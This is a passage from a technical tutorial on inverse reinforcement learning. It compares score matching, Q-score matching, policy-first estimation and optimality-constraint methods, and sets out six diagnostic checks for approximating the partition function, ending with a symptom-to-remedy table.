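Score matching needs a differentiable model of the dynamics and a smooth reward. If R = −θ|u|, the second derivative is zero at every demonstration with u ≠ 0, so J is ½θ² and its minimum is the useless answer θ = 0. Limits on the controls also cause errors, because the integration by parts assumes that the density falls to zero at the edges. In the earlier example of a driver who wants more acceleration than the car can deliver, score matching and a Gaussian that ignores the limit both give θ = 0.70 instead of 4.

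### Score matching and separate peaks

The score describes only the slope at each point, so it depends little on how much probability each of several separate peaks contains. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) illustrate this in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* with mixtures of two Gaussians that have very different proportions but almost identical scores. Score matching, like a Laplace approximation at the demonstrations, therefore cannot learn the preference for passing on the right in the example of two routes around an obstacle.

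*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) explains that with unlimited data, score matching still finds the right proportions of the peaks if the density between them is not zero. In practice, there may be almost no data between the peaks. For the two-peaked reward with θ = 10, only about one demonstration in 10,000 falls within 0.3 of the midpoint.

To remedy this, OuYang and colleagues add different amounts of noise to the data and train a classifier to tell the noise levels apart. With enough noise the peaks merge, and the classifier's probabilities depend on the peaks' proportions. They prove that the true distributions are the only minimum of the classification objective combined with score matching. Using this method for IRL would take more work, because the distribution of noisy controls is generally no longer the exponential of a weighted sum of the original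 features.

For now, ordinary score matching suits problems where the reward is smooth and the demonstrations show a single manoeuvre. A few pairwise comparisons could then supply the preferences between manoeuvres.

### Q-score matching

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, match slopes for one action at a time. In soft value iteration, log π(u | x) = Q(x, u) − V(x), and V does not depend on the action, so

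∇_u log π(u | x) = ∇_u Q(x, u).

The derivatives no longer pass through the dynamics. The method, LFIRL, has five steps, none of which requires going back to an earlier one.

1. Train a diffusion policy, a network that learns to remove noise from noisy copies of the demonstrated actions. The noise it predicts, suitably rescaled, is an estimate of the score.
2. Fit a network Q whose slope matches this score. An extra term pushes the value of each demonstrated action above that of nearby actions by a fixed margin.
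3. Estimate V(x) = log ∫ exp(Q(x, u)) du by regression, using actions drawn from a reference policy such as a uniform one.
4. Choose a function b(x) to add to Q and V, because the slopes do not determine it.
5. Compute the reward Q(x, u) − γV(x′) and fit a network to the results.

Step 3 still contains an integral, but over a single action. Step 4 is largely a convention, because changing b adds b(x) − γb(x′) to the reward, a potential term that cannot be inferred from demonstrations. LFIRL sets b to keep the rewards small and to give states where the task has ended a value of zero.

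The researchers compared LFIRL with eight other methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block, and turning a pen in a robot hand. The table shows training time, including time spent training the diffusion policy, and the correlation between learned and true rewards. The comparison columns show the fastest and the most accurate of the other methods on each task.

| Task | Hours, LFIRL | Hours, fastest other | Correlation, LFIRL | Correlation, best other |
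|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

LFIRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative, with similar or slightly better accuracy on most tasks. However, correlation does not measure the scale of the reward, and a fairly high correlation did not guarantee good behaviour. New policies trained on the learned reward solved the small maze 98% of the time, but the medium and large mazes only 39% and 31% of the time.

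The margin in step 2 distorts Q because it requires every demonstrated action to be better than its neighbours, whereas a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model often chooses a slightly worse one. Results were also sensitive to the size of the margin. In the small maze, halving it lowered the success rate from 98% to 57%, and doubling it lowered the rate to 61%. The method also has the usual difficulty with separate peaks, since the proof that slopes determine Q up to b(x) covers only connected regions of actions.

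The reference policy acts as the base measure, and the choice of reference also affected the results. On a simulated hopping robot, a Gaussian reference gave a return of 3,868, compared with 3,414 for a uniform one. On a swimming robot, the uniform reference did better, with 285 against 208.

### Estimating the policy first

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations is equivalent to IRL restricted to rewards of the form log π(u | x). For such a reward, exp(r) integrates to one over the actions in every state, so soft value iteration gives V = 0 everywhere and Z = 1. Rawat and Rust warn that this reward is generally not the true one.

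*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns it into a reward with a definite meaning by adding one assumption. The user chooses a distribution μ over actions and specifies the average reward g(x) under μ in each state x. For example, one might know that doing nothing earns zero. The method, GenPQR, has three steps.

1. Estimate log π(u | x), by classification if the actions are finite.
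2. Solve Q(x, u) = log π(u | x) − g(x) + γE[Q(x′, u′)], where u′ comes from μ. Repeated regression on recorded transitions is enough, because this equation is linear in Q.
3. Set r(x, u) = Q(x, u) − E_μ[Q(x, ·)] + g(x).

The assumption about μ fixes the potential term, which the demonstrations do not determine. For example, for a single control u with reward −θu²/2, log π(u) = −θu²/2 + ½ log(θ/2π). If g = 0 and u² has mean w under μ, step 3 gives r = −θ(u² − w)/2. The normalising term ½ log(θ/2π) cancels, so r differs from the true reward only by the constant θw/2.

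With continuous actions, step 1 estimates a conditional density, and the average over μ becomes an integral over one action. This integral is relatively easy because it averages Q, not exp(Q), over a distribution the user can choose. The harder integral is the one that normalizes the density estimate over the actions in every state. For a seven-joint arm, this integral has seven dimensions instead of 350, and some density models, such as Gaussian mixtures, are normalized automatically.

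The published comparisons use finite sets of actions and continuous states. With 200 trajectories, GenPQR had a mean squared reward error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that depends on how often one reference action occurs. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. In a test with 20 actions, estimating g from a second dataset reduced GenPQR's error to 0.210. With the true policy and the true g, the error was 0.097, so estimating these two quantities accounted for about half of the 0.210.

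The method avoids Z but needs broad data. A small error in a probability near zero causes a large error in its logarithm. The error bound for GenPQR therefore contains a factor of 1/√p, where p is the lowest probability of any action. If the demonstrator takes its rarest action once in 10,000 times, this factor is 100. The demonstrations must also cover the states that μ would lead to. If a recorded driver never brakes hard, the learned reward for hard braking depends entirely on how the density model extrapolates.

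A reward with a few named features can do better because every demonstration helps estimate the same weights. For such rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a weighted squared error in θ falls in proportion to 1/N, without requiring uniform coverage of the states. But their method has to solve the control problem. GenPQR is the better choice when there are many recordings of varied behaviour but no simulator. Someone who only wants to compare policies under the original dynamics can stop after step 1, because log π gives the same differences in value as the normalised reward.

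### Requiring the demonstrator to be optimal

The last approach discards the probability model and looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Let V now be the ordinary optimal value function, and define the loss from taking action u in state x as

s(x, u) = V(x) − r(x, u) − γE[V(x′)].

The demonstrator is optimal if s is never negative and its average over the demonstrated states and actions is zero. Both conditions are linear in r and V, so if r and V are weighted sums of known features, a linear program can find the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) solves a version of this problem for finite states and actions, with two constraints for every state–action pair. On the ten-level grid for the robot arm, that would mean 2 × 10²¹ constraints.

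*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) handles continuous spaces by checking the constraints only at randomly drawn states and actions. The method allows violations of up to ε and minimises ε. To exclude constant rewards, it also requires s to integrate to one over all states and actions. If the constraints hold everywhere with tolerance ε, the demonstrator is within (2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ) of optimal, which is 101ε at γ = 0.99.

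Their test problem had 12 weights, nine for the cost and three for the value function. By their formula, about 15,000 random constraints are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the solution violates the condition in at most 1% of the space. This number does not depend on the dimension of the space, but the width of a region with 1% of the volume does. In the arm's 21-dimensional space of states and torques, a cube of that volume spans 80% of every variable's range. Ruling out violations in cubes a tenth as wide as the space would take on the order of 10²¹ constraints, as many as on the grid. Kamoutsi and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and recommend the method for small to medium-sized problems. They suggest that drawing constraints near the demonstrator's states might scale better, but leave this for future work.

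Their experiment had one state variable and one control, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Over 1,000 runs, the method needed far fewer samples than the theory required. It needed many more when the dynamics were unknown and had to be sampled from a simulator.

The assumption of optimality is a more basic limitation for human data. In the quadratic example, the scatter that identified θ = 4 counts only as a violation of optimality. The normalisation sets the scale of the learned reward, so the scale contains no information about the demonstrator. The approach also naturally produces a set of rewards rather than a single one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that algorithms for learning the whole set need very large amounts of data when there are many states. To reduce this need, it assumes that the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features.

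Constraints work best when the demonstrator is an automatic controller and the problem has a simple structure. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) first estimates the expert's feedback gain, the matrix that turns states into controls. It then solves a convex program for a cost that makes this gain optimal. A few matrix inequalities replace the infinite list of constraints, so the method does not need to grid or randomly sample the state space.

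## Testing whether an approximation is good enough

Real demonstrations come without the true reward or the true Z, so nobody can check a fit against the right answer. The optimiser may converge and the likelihood may rise while the learned weights are badly wrong. The six checks below detect different errors. Those that detect programming mistakes and bad samples come first, because these make the later results hard to interpret.

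### 1. Recover a known reward

One way to test an approximation is to use a system with an exact formula for Z, draw demonstrations from the exact model at a chosen θ, and run the complete fitting procedure on them. Linear dynamics with a quadratic reward are convenient because the backward recursion gives both Z and a Gaussian policy to sample from. The fitted θ is best compared with the estimate that the exact likelihood gives for the same demonstrations, rather than with the θ that generated them, because sampling noise affects both fits in much the same way and comparing them removes most of it. In the quadratic example with θ = 4 and 100 controls, even the exact estimate from 20 demonstrations has a standard error of θ√(2/(Nd)), about 0.13.

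The check finds missing determinants, lost factors of ½, wrong signs and forgotten importance weights. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) warn in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that subtle bugs can make such estimates extremely inaccurate with little sign that anything is wrong. Many of these mistakes change only the overall scale of θ, so comparing only the ratios between its weights would miss them.

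The test should also match the intended application in its number of controls, features, demonstrations and samples. Grosse and colleagues caution that an estimator's results on small problems may not carry over to hard ones. For instance, a million uniform samples recover θ to within about 10% with 20 controls but are useless with 100.

A Laplace approximation is exact for a quadratic reward, so a quadratic reward is too easy a test. A harder test gives each of d controls its own two-peaked reward, −θ(u² − 1)². The total reward then has 2^d peaks, but Z is still a one-dimensional integral raised to the power d, and one can sample each control separately. The test should also compare the spread of the trajectories, because in the point-mass test of guided cost learning, versions without the importance weights or the entropy bonus still got the mean path right.

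Passing this check is not evidence that people behave like the model. The check also cannot detect a badly chosen base measure, because the demonstrations were generated using the same measure.

### 2. Compute the effective sample size

A thousand samples are worth little if one of them has nearly all the weight. The effective sample size is

(Σ_j w_j)² / Σ_j w_j².

The effective sample size is 16/4 = 4.0 for weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 169/103, or about 1.6, for weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1. It is roughly the number of draws from the model itself that would be as informative as the weighted set. With enough samples, it approaches M/ρ. Shkurti points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)* that the best proposal changes whenever the cost does, so the effective sample size needs recomputing at the final θ.

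An effective sample size near 1 usually means that the proposal is far from the model, but a high one is much weaker evidence that the two are close. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that the formula always gives a number between 1 and the number of samples, M, even when the weights have infinite variance. Another diagnostic, k̂, measures how heavy the tail of the largest weights is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) finds that the effective sample size is highly unreliable for ordinary importance sampling when k̂ exceeds ½.

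The formula also doesn't depend on which feature we want to average. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 under the model is a near-collision. A thousand exact draws from the model have an effective sample size of 1,000, yet 90% of such sets contain no near-collision, so the estimate of its frequency is zero. Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing w with |f|w for a feature f. A set with a single near-collision then has an effective sample size of 1 for that feature.

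The most serious problem is that the effective sample size can be high even when every sample misses the same region. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, fitted a single Gaussian sampler to a target with 40 separate peaks. In 50 dimensions, its effective sample size was 99.7% of the maximum, but the same measure computed from samples of the target was zero. The sampler's estimate of log Z was off by 3.66, close to the error of log 40 ≈ 3.69 expected if it had found only one peak. In two dimensions, where the Gaussian did not fit a single peak as closely, the effective sample size was only 7.7%.

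As in the earlier example of two routes around an obstacle, peaks that the approximation misses distort the learned weights θ only if changing θ changes those peaks' share of Z.

The demonstrations partly solve this problem when q has a computable density, because one can calculate exp(R)/q for each demonstration and compare it with the samples' weights. In the 40-peak problem, the average log weight was −3.7 on the sampler's own draws and at least 164 on draws from the true distribution. A large gap like this reveals a route that the sampler missed, but only if someone demonstrated it.

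### 3. Change the samples and watch θ

One way to test an approximation is to repeat the fit with twice as many samples, and then with a different generator, such as another planner or a wider proposal distribution. The quantity to compare across fits is the learned θ rather than Z, because only errors in log Z that vary with θ affect the reward.

Once M is well above ρ, the systematic part of the sampling error falls roughly in proportion to 1/M. If doubling the samples moves θ from 4.4 to 4.2, the limit is probably near 4.0. Distinguishing such a trend from chance requires several random seeds. When M is far below ρ, doubling the samples reveals little, because both sets lack the same rare, heavily weighted trajectories.

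Changing the generator reveals errors that taking more samples cannot remove. In the earlier example of unweighted samples around each demonstration, the learned θ was 2.47 or 3.24 depending only on how widely the samples were spread. But if someone believes that drivers really choose from the planner's list, a new generator is a new model of the driver, and a change in θ measures how much the conclusion depends on that belief.

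Agreement between generators is reassuring only if they would fail in different ways. Grosse and colleagues relay the statistician Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can return nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth. For example, if two planners never generate trajectories that cross a lane marking, both estimates of the partition function will omit overtaking, and their agreement won't reveal the error.

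### 4. Bracket log Z

Annealed importance sampling replaces one large jump from the proposal to the model with many small ones. Let h₀ be a function that is easy to sample from and has a known integral Z₀, such as a Gaussian curve over the controls. Let h_K = exp(R) at the θ of interest, and define intermediate functions

h_k(u) = h₀(u)^(1−k/K) · h_K(u)^(k/K).

A forward run has four steps.

1. Draw u from the distribution proportional to h₀ and set w = Z₀.
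2. Multiply w by h₁(u)/h₀(u).
3. Move u with one or more Metropolis–Hastings steps that leave the distribution proportional to h₁ unchanged.
4. Repeat the multiplication and the move for each later k, stopping after the multiplication by h_K(u)/h_{K−1}(u).

The expected value of w is exactly Z, even if each stage has too few moves for u to settle. The proof compares the forward run with a reverse run, which starts with an exact draw from the model and goes through the same stages backwards. The ratio w/Z is the density of the visited states under the reverse run divided by their density under the forward run, and the expected value of this ratio over forward runs is always 1.

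As with ordinary importance sampling, log w underestimates log Z on average. For reverse runs, the product v of the ratios h_{k−1}/h_k has average Z₀/Z, so log v underestimates log(Z₀/Z) on average, and log(Z₀/v) therefore overestimates log Z on average. The probability that log w is more than 5 above log Z is below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the same bound applies to the probability that log(Z₀/v) is more than 5 below log Z.

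A constructed calculation shows how fast the bracket narrows. It uses the quadratic example with d = 100, starting from the model at θ = 1 and ending at θ = 4, where log Z is 22.58. It assumes that each move produces a fresh exact draw.

| Steps K | Average from forward runs | Average from reverse runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −58.1 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 27.9 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 22.6 |

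Starting from another value of θ is useful more generally. For a linear reward, every intermediate function is then the model at an intermediate θ, and the runs bracket the difference in log Z between the two values of θ, which is what affects learning.

Exact draws for the reverse runs are hard to get. A lower bound only requires finding regions that contribute to Z, but an upper bound requires evidence that no other regions do. Grosse and colleagues use simulated data, because the hidden values that generated the data are an exact draw from the distribution they need. For trajectories, exact draws are available in linear-quadratic systems, on small grids and in the two-peaked test above. The upper and lower bounds should therefore be computed together on a test problem that resembles the real one.

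Starting the reverse runs from real demonstrations gives only a rough check, because the demonstrations are not exact draws from the model unless people follow it at the current θ. If the model's distribution has two peaks and the demonstrations all lie near one of them, the supposed upper bound can fall below log Z.

Annealing helps with separate peaks but can still fail. Blumenthal and colleagues report that, in a physics example with 20 two-valued variables, an ordinary Markov chain took about a million steps to leave one peak, while annealed runs produced independent samples in 100 steps. They add that performance depends heavily on the choice of intermediate stages. Blessing and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo, a relative of annealing that copies heavily weighted runs and drops others, on the 40-peak problem in 50 dimensions and found an error of about 691 in log Z.

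How narrow the bracket must be depends on its use. Grosse and colleagues treat errors of a few units as negligible, but they need only one constant for a whole dataset. In IRL, Z depends on the starting state, so an error of 1 in log Z for each of 50 demonstrations with different starts adds up to 50 in the total log-likelihood.

### 5. Score held-out demonstrations on neutral trajectories

The next step is to compare the candidate rewards on demonstrations that none of them was fitted to. It is best to hold out whole drives or all of a person's data, because neighbouring pieces of one recording are nearly duplicates. For each held-out demonstration, we can generate alternative trajectories with a planner that none of the compared methods used, then calculate the probability each reward gives to the human trajectory. Scoring every method on one method's own candidate trajectories, as in the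 SMIRL comparison, favours the reward fitted to such trajectories.

Comparing the scores with that of a zero reward makes them easier to interpret, since any learned reward that does worse is misleading on this list. It also helps to score each reward again after multiplying it by a single factor, fitted on separate scenes. If rescaling fixes a bad score, the ratios between the weights were useful and only the scale was wrong for this list.

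Methods are best compared scene by scene. If the difference in log-probability between two rewards averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1 across scenes, 50 scenes give a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to tell which reward is better. With 400 scenes, the standard error falls to 0.05.

This check detects overfitting and rewards that depend on one method's sampler. It misses any manoeuvre that is not on the neutral list, and it cannot distinguish rewards that predict the same behaviour under the original dynamics but different behaviour under new ones.

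### 6. Optimise the learned reward from scratch

The final test is to freeze the reward and give it to a fresh optimiser with a random starting point, in conditions that the demonstrations did not cover. New starting states and moved obstacles are good conditions to try first, followed by changed dynamics if the reward has to work under them. Some human demonstrations should also be recorded in the new conditions for comparison. The pouring reward from guided cost learning failed this test, although the policy trained alongside it had poured well.

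When optimising the learned reward produces bad behaviour, the reward of that behaviour can be compared with that of the human trajectories. If the human trajectories score higher, the optimiser has failed and the reward may be fine. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the problem is in the reward itself.

Checking the best trajectory does not test the scale of the reward, so anyone who needs probabilities should also sample trajectories from the model and compare the average and spread of their features with those of human trajectories. A good result applies only to the conditions tested.

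### How much precision is enough

The sampling error in the demonstrations provides a natural tolerance for the approximation error. Learning matches E_θ[f] to f̄, which is uncertain because there are only N demonstrations. For a single feature with variance C under the model, the standard error of f̄ is √(C/N). In the quadratic example with 20 demonstrations, the average of ‖u‖²/2 is 12.5 with a standard error of 0.4. An approximation error of a third of that standard error, about 1% of the average, would increase the total error in θ by only about 5%. With more demonstrations, the standard error is smaller, so the approximation needs to be more accurate. With several features, the comparison should include combinations of features that hardly vary, since small errors in the averages of these combinations change the weights most.

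Noise that changes at every update does less harm than a persistent error. If trajectories could be drawn exactly from the current model, one new trajectory per update would give a gradient that is correct on average, and small steps would average out the noise. A fixed set of samples repeats the same error at every update, so small steps don't average it out.

Recent evidence from language models suggests that a rough estimate of Z is sometimes good enough. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for a computer proof checker. Their method, α-DPG, aims for the base model's distribution over answers with the incorrect ones removed, so Z for each problem is the base model's probability of answering correctly. Estimating Z from 128 answers generated in advance gave no clear advantage over using the four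 answers per problem that training already produced.

For a problem that the base model solves half the time, estimating Z from four of its answers gives a relative standard error of 50%, and using 128 answers reduces this to 9%. But the result may not carry over to IRL with continuous controls.

The target in α-DPG is fixed because the base model and proof checker do not change during training. An error in Z rescales the training signal for one problem but does not change which answers are correct. In IRL, Z changes with the reward being learned, and an error in its gradient changes the final learned reward. Z in α-DPG is also a success rate between 0 and 1, whereas Z over continuous trajectories can depend on rare trajectories with very large weights.

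The algorithm also limits the effect of bad estimates. Kruszewski and colleagues never let Z fall below 0.0001, and they cap the training signal at 10. Z enters only as Z^(α − 1), where α sets the balance between accuracy and variety. At α = 0.9, halving Z changes the affected term by only 7%. Their scores measure how many theorems the model proves, so they test the policy rather than a learned reward. The experiment supports using few samples in that setting, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks above.

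### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A known reward comes back with the wrong scale | Missing determinant, factor or importance weights | Compare each term with the exact linear-quadratic formula |
| θ keeps growing while its ratios stay steady | Demonstrated features lie outside or on the edge of the sampled ones | Run the convex-hull test; add better trajectories or more demonstrations |
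| Effective sample size near 1 | Proposal too narrow or too far from the current model | Widen or retrain it, anneal, or use fewer control parameters |
| High effective sample size, but much larger weights on demonstrations | Sampler misses a route that people use | Add a sampler for that route and weight by the mixture density |
| θ moves when the number of samples doubles | Sampling error | Improve the proposal, then add samples |
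| θ moves only when the generator changes | Generator acts as the base measure, or misses a region | Restore the weights, or choose the measure openly and keep it fixed |
| Wide gap between forward and reverse runs | Too few stages, or chains that stall | Add stages where the gap is largest; use moves that cross between peaks |
| Held-out score below that of a zero reward | Wrong scale, or overfitting | Fit one scale factor on separate scenes; if that fails, simplify the reward |
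| Optimised behaviour is bad but scores above human behaviour | Reward is valid only near the demonstrations | Add the bad trajectories to the samples and refit |
| Optimised behaviour is bad and scores below human behaviour | Optimiser failed | Fix the optimiser before judging the reward |
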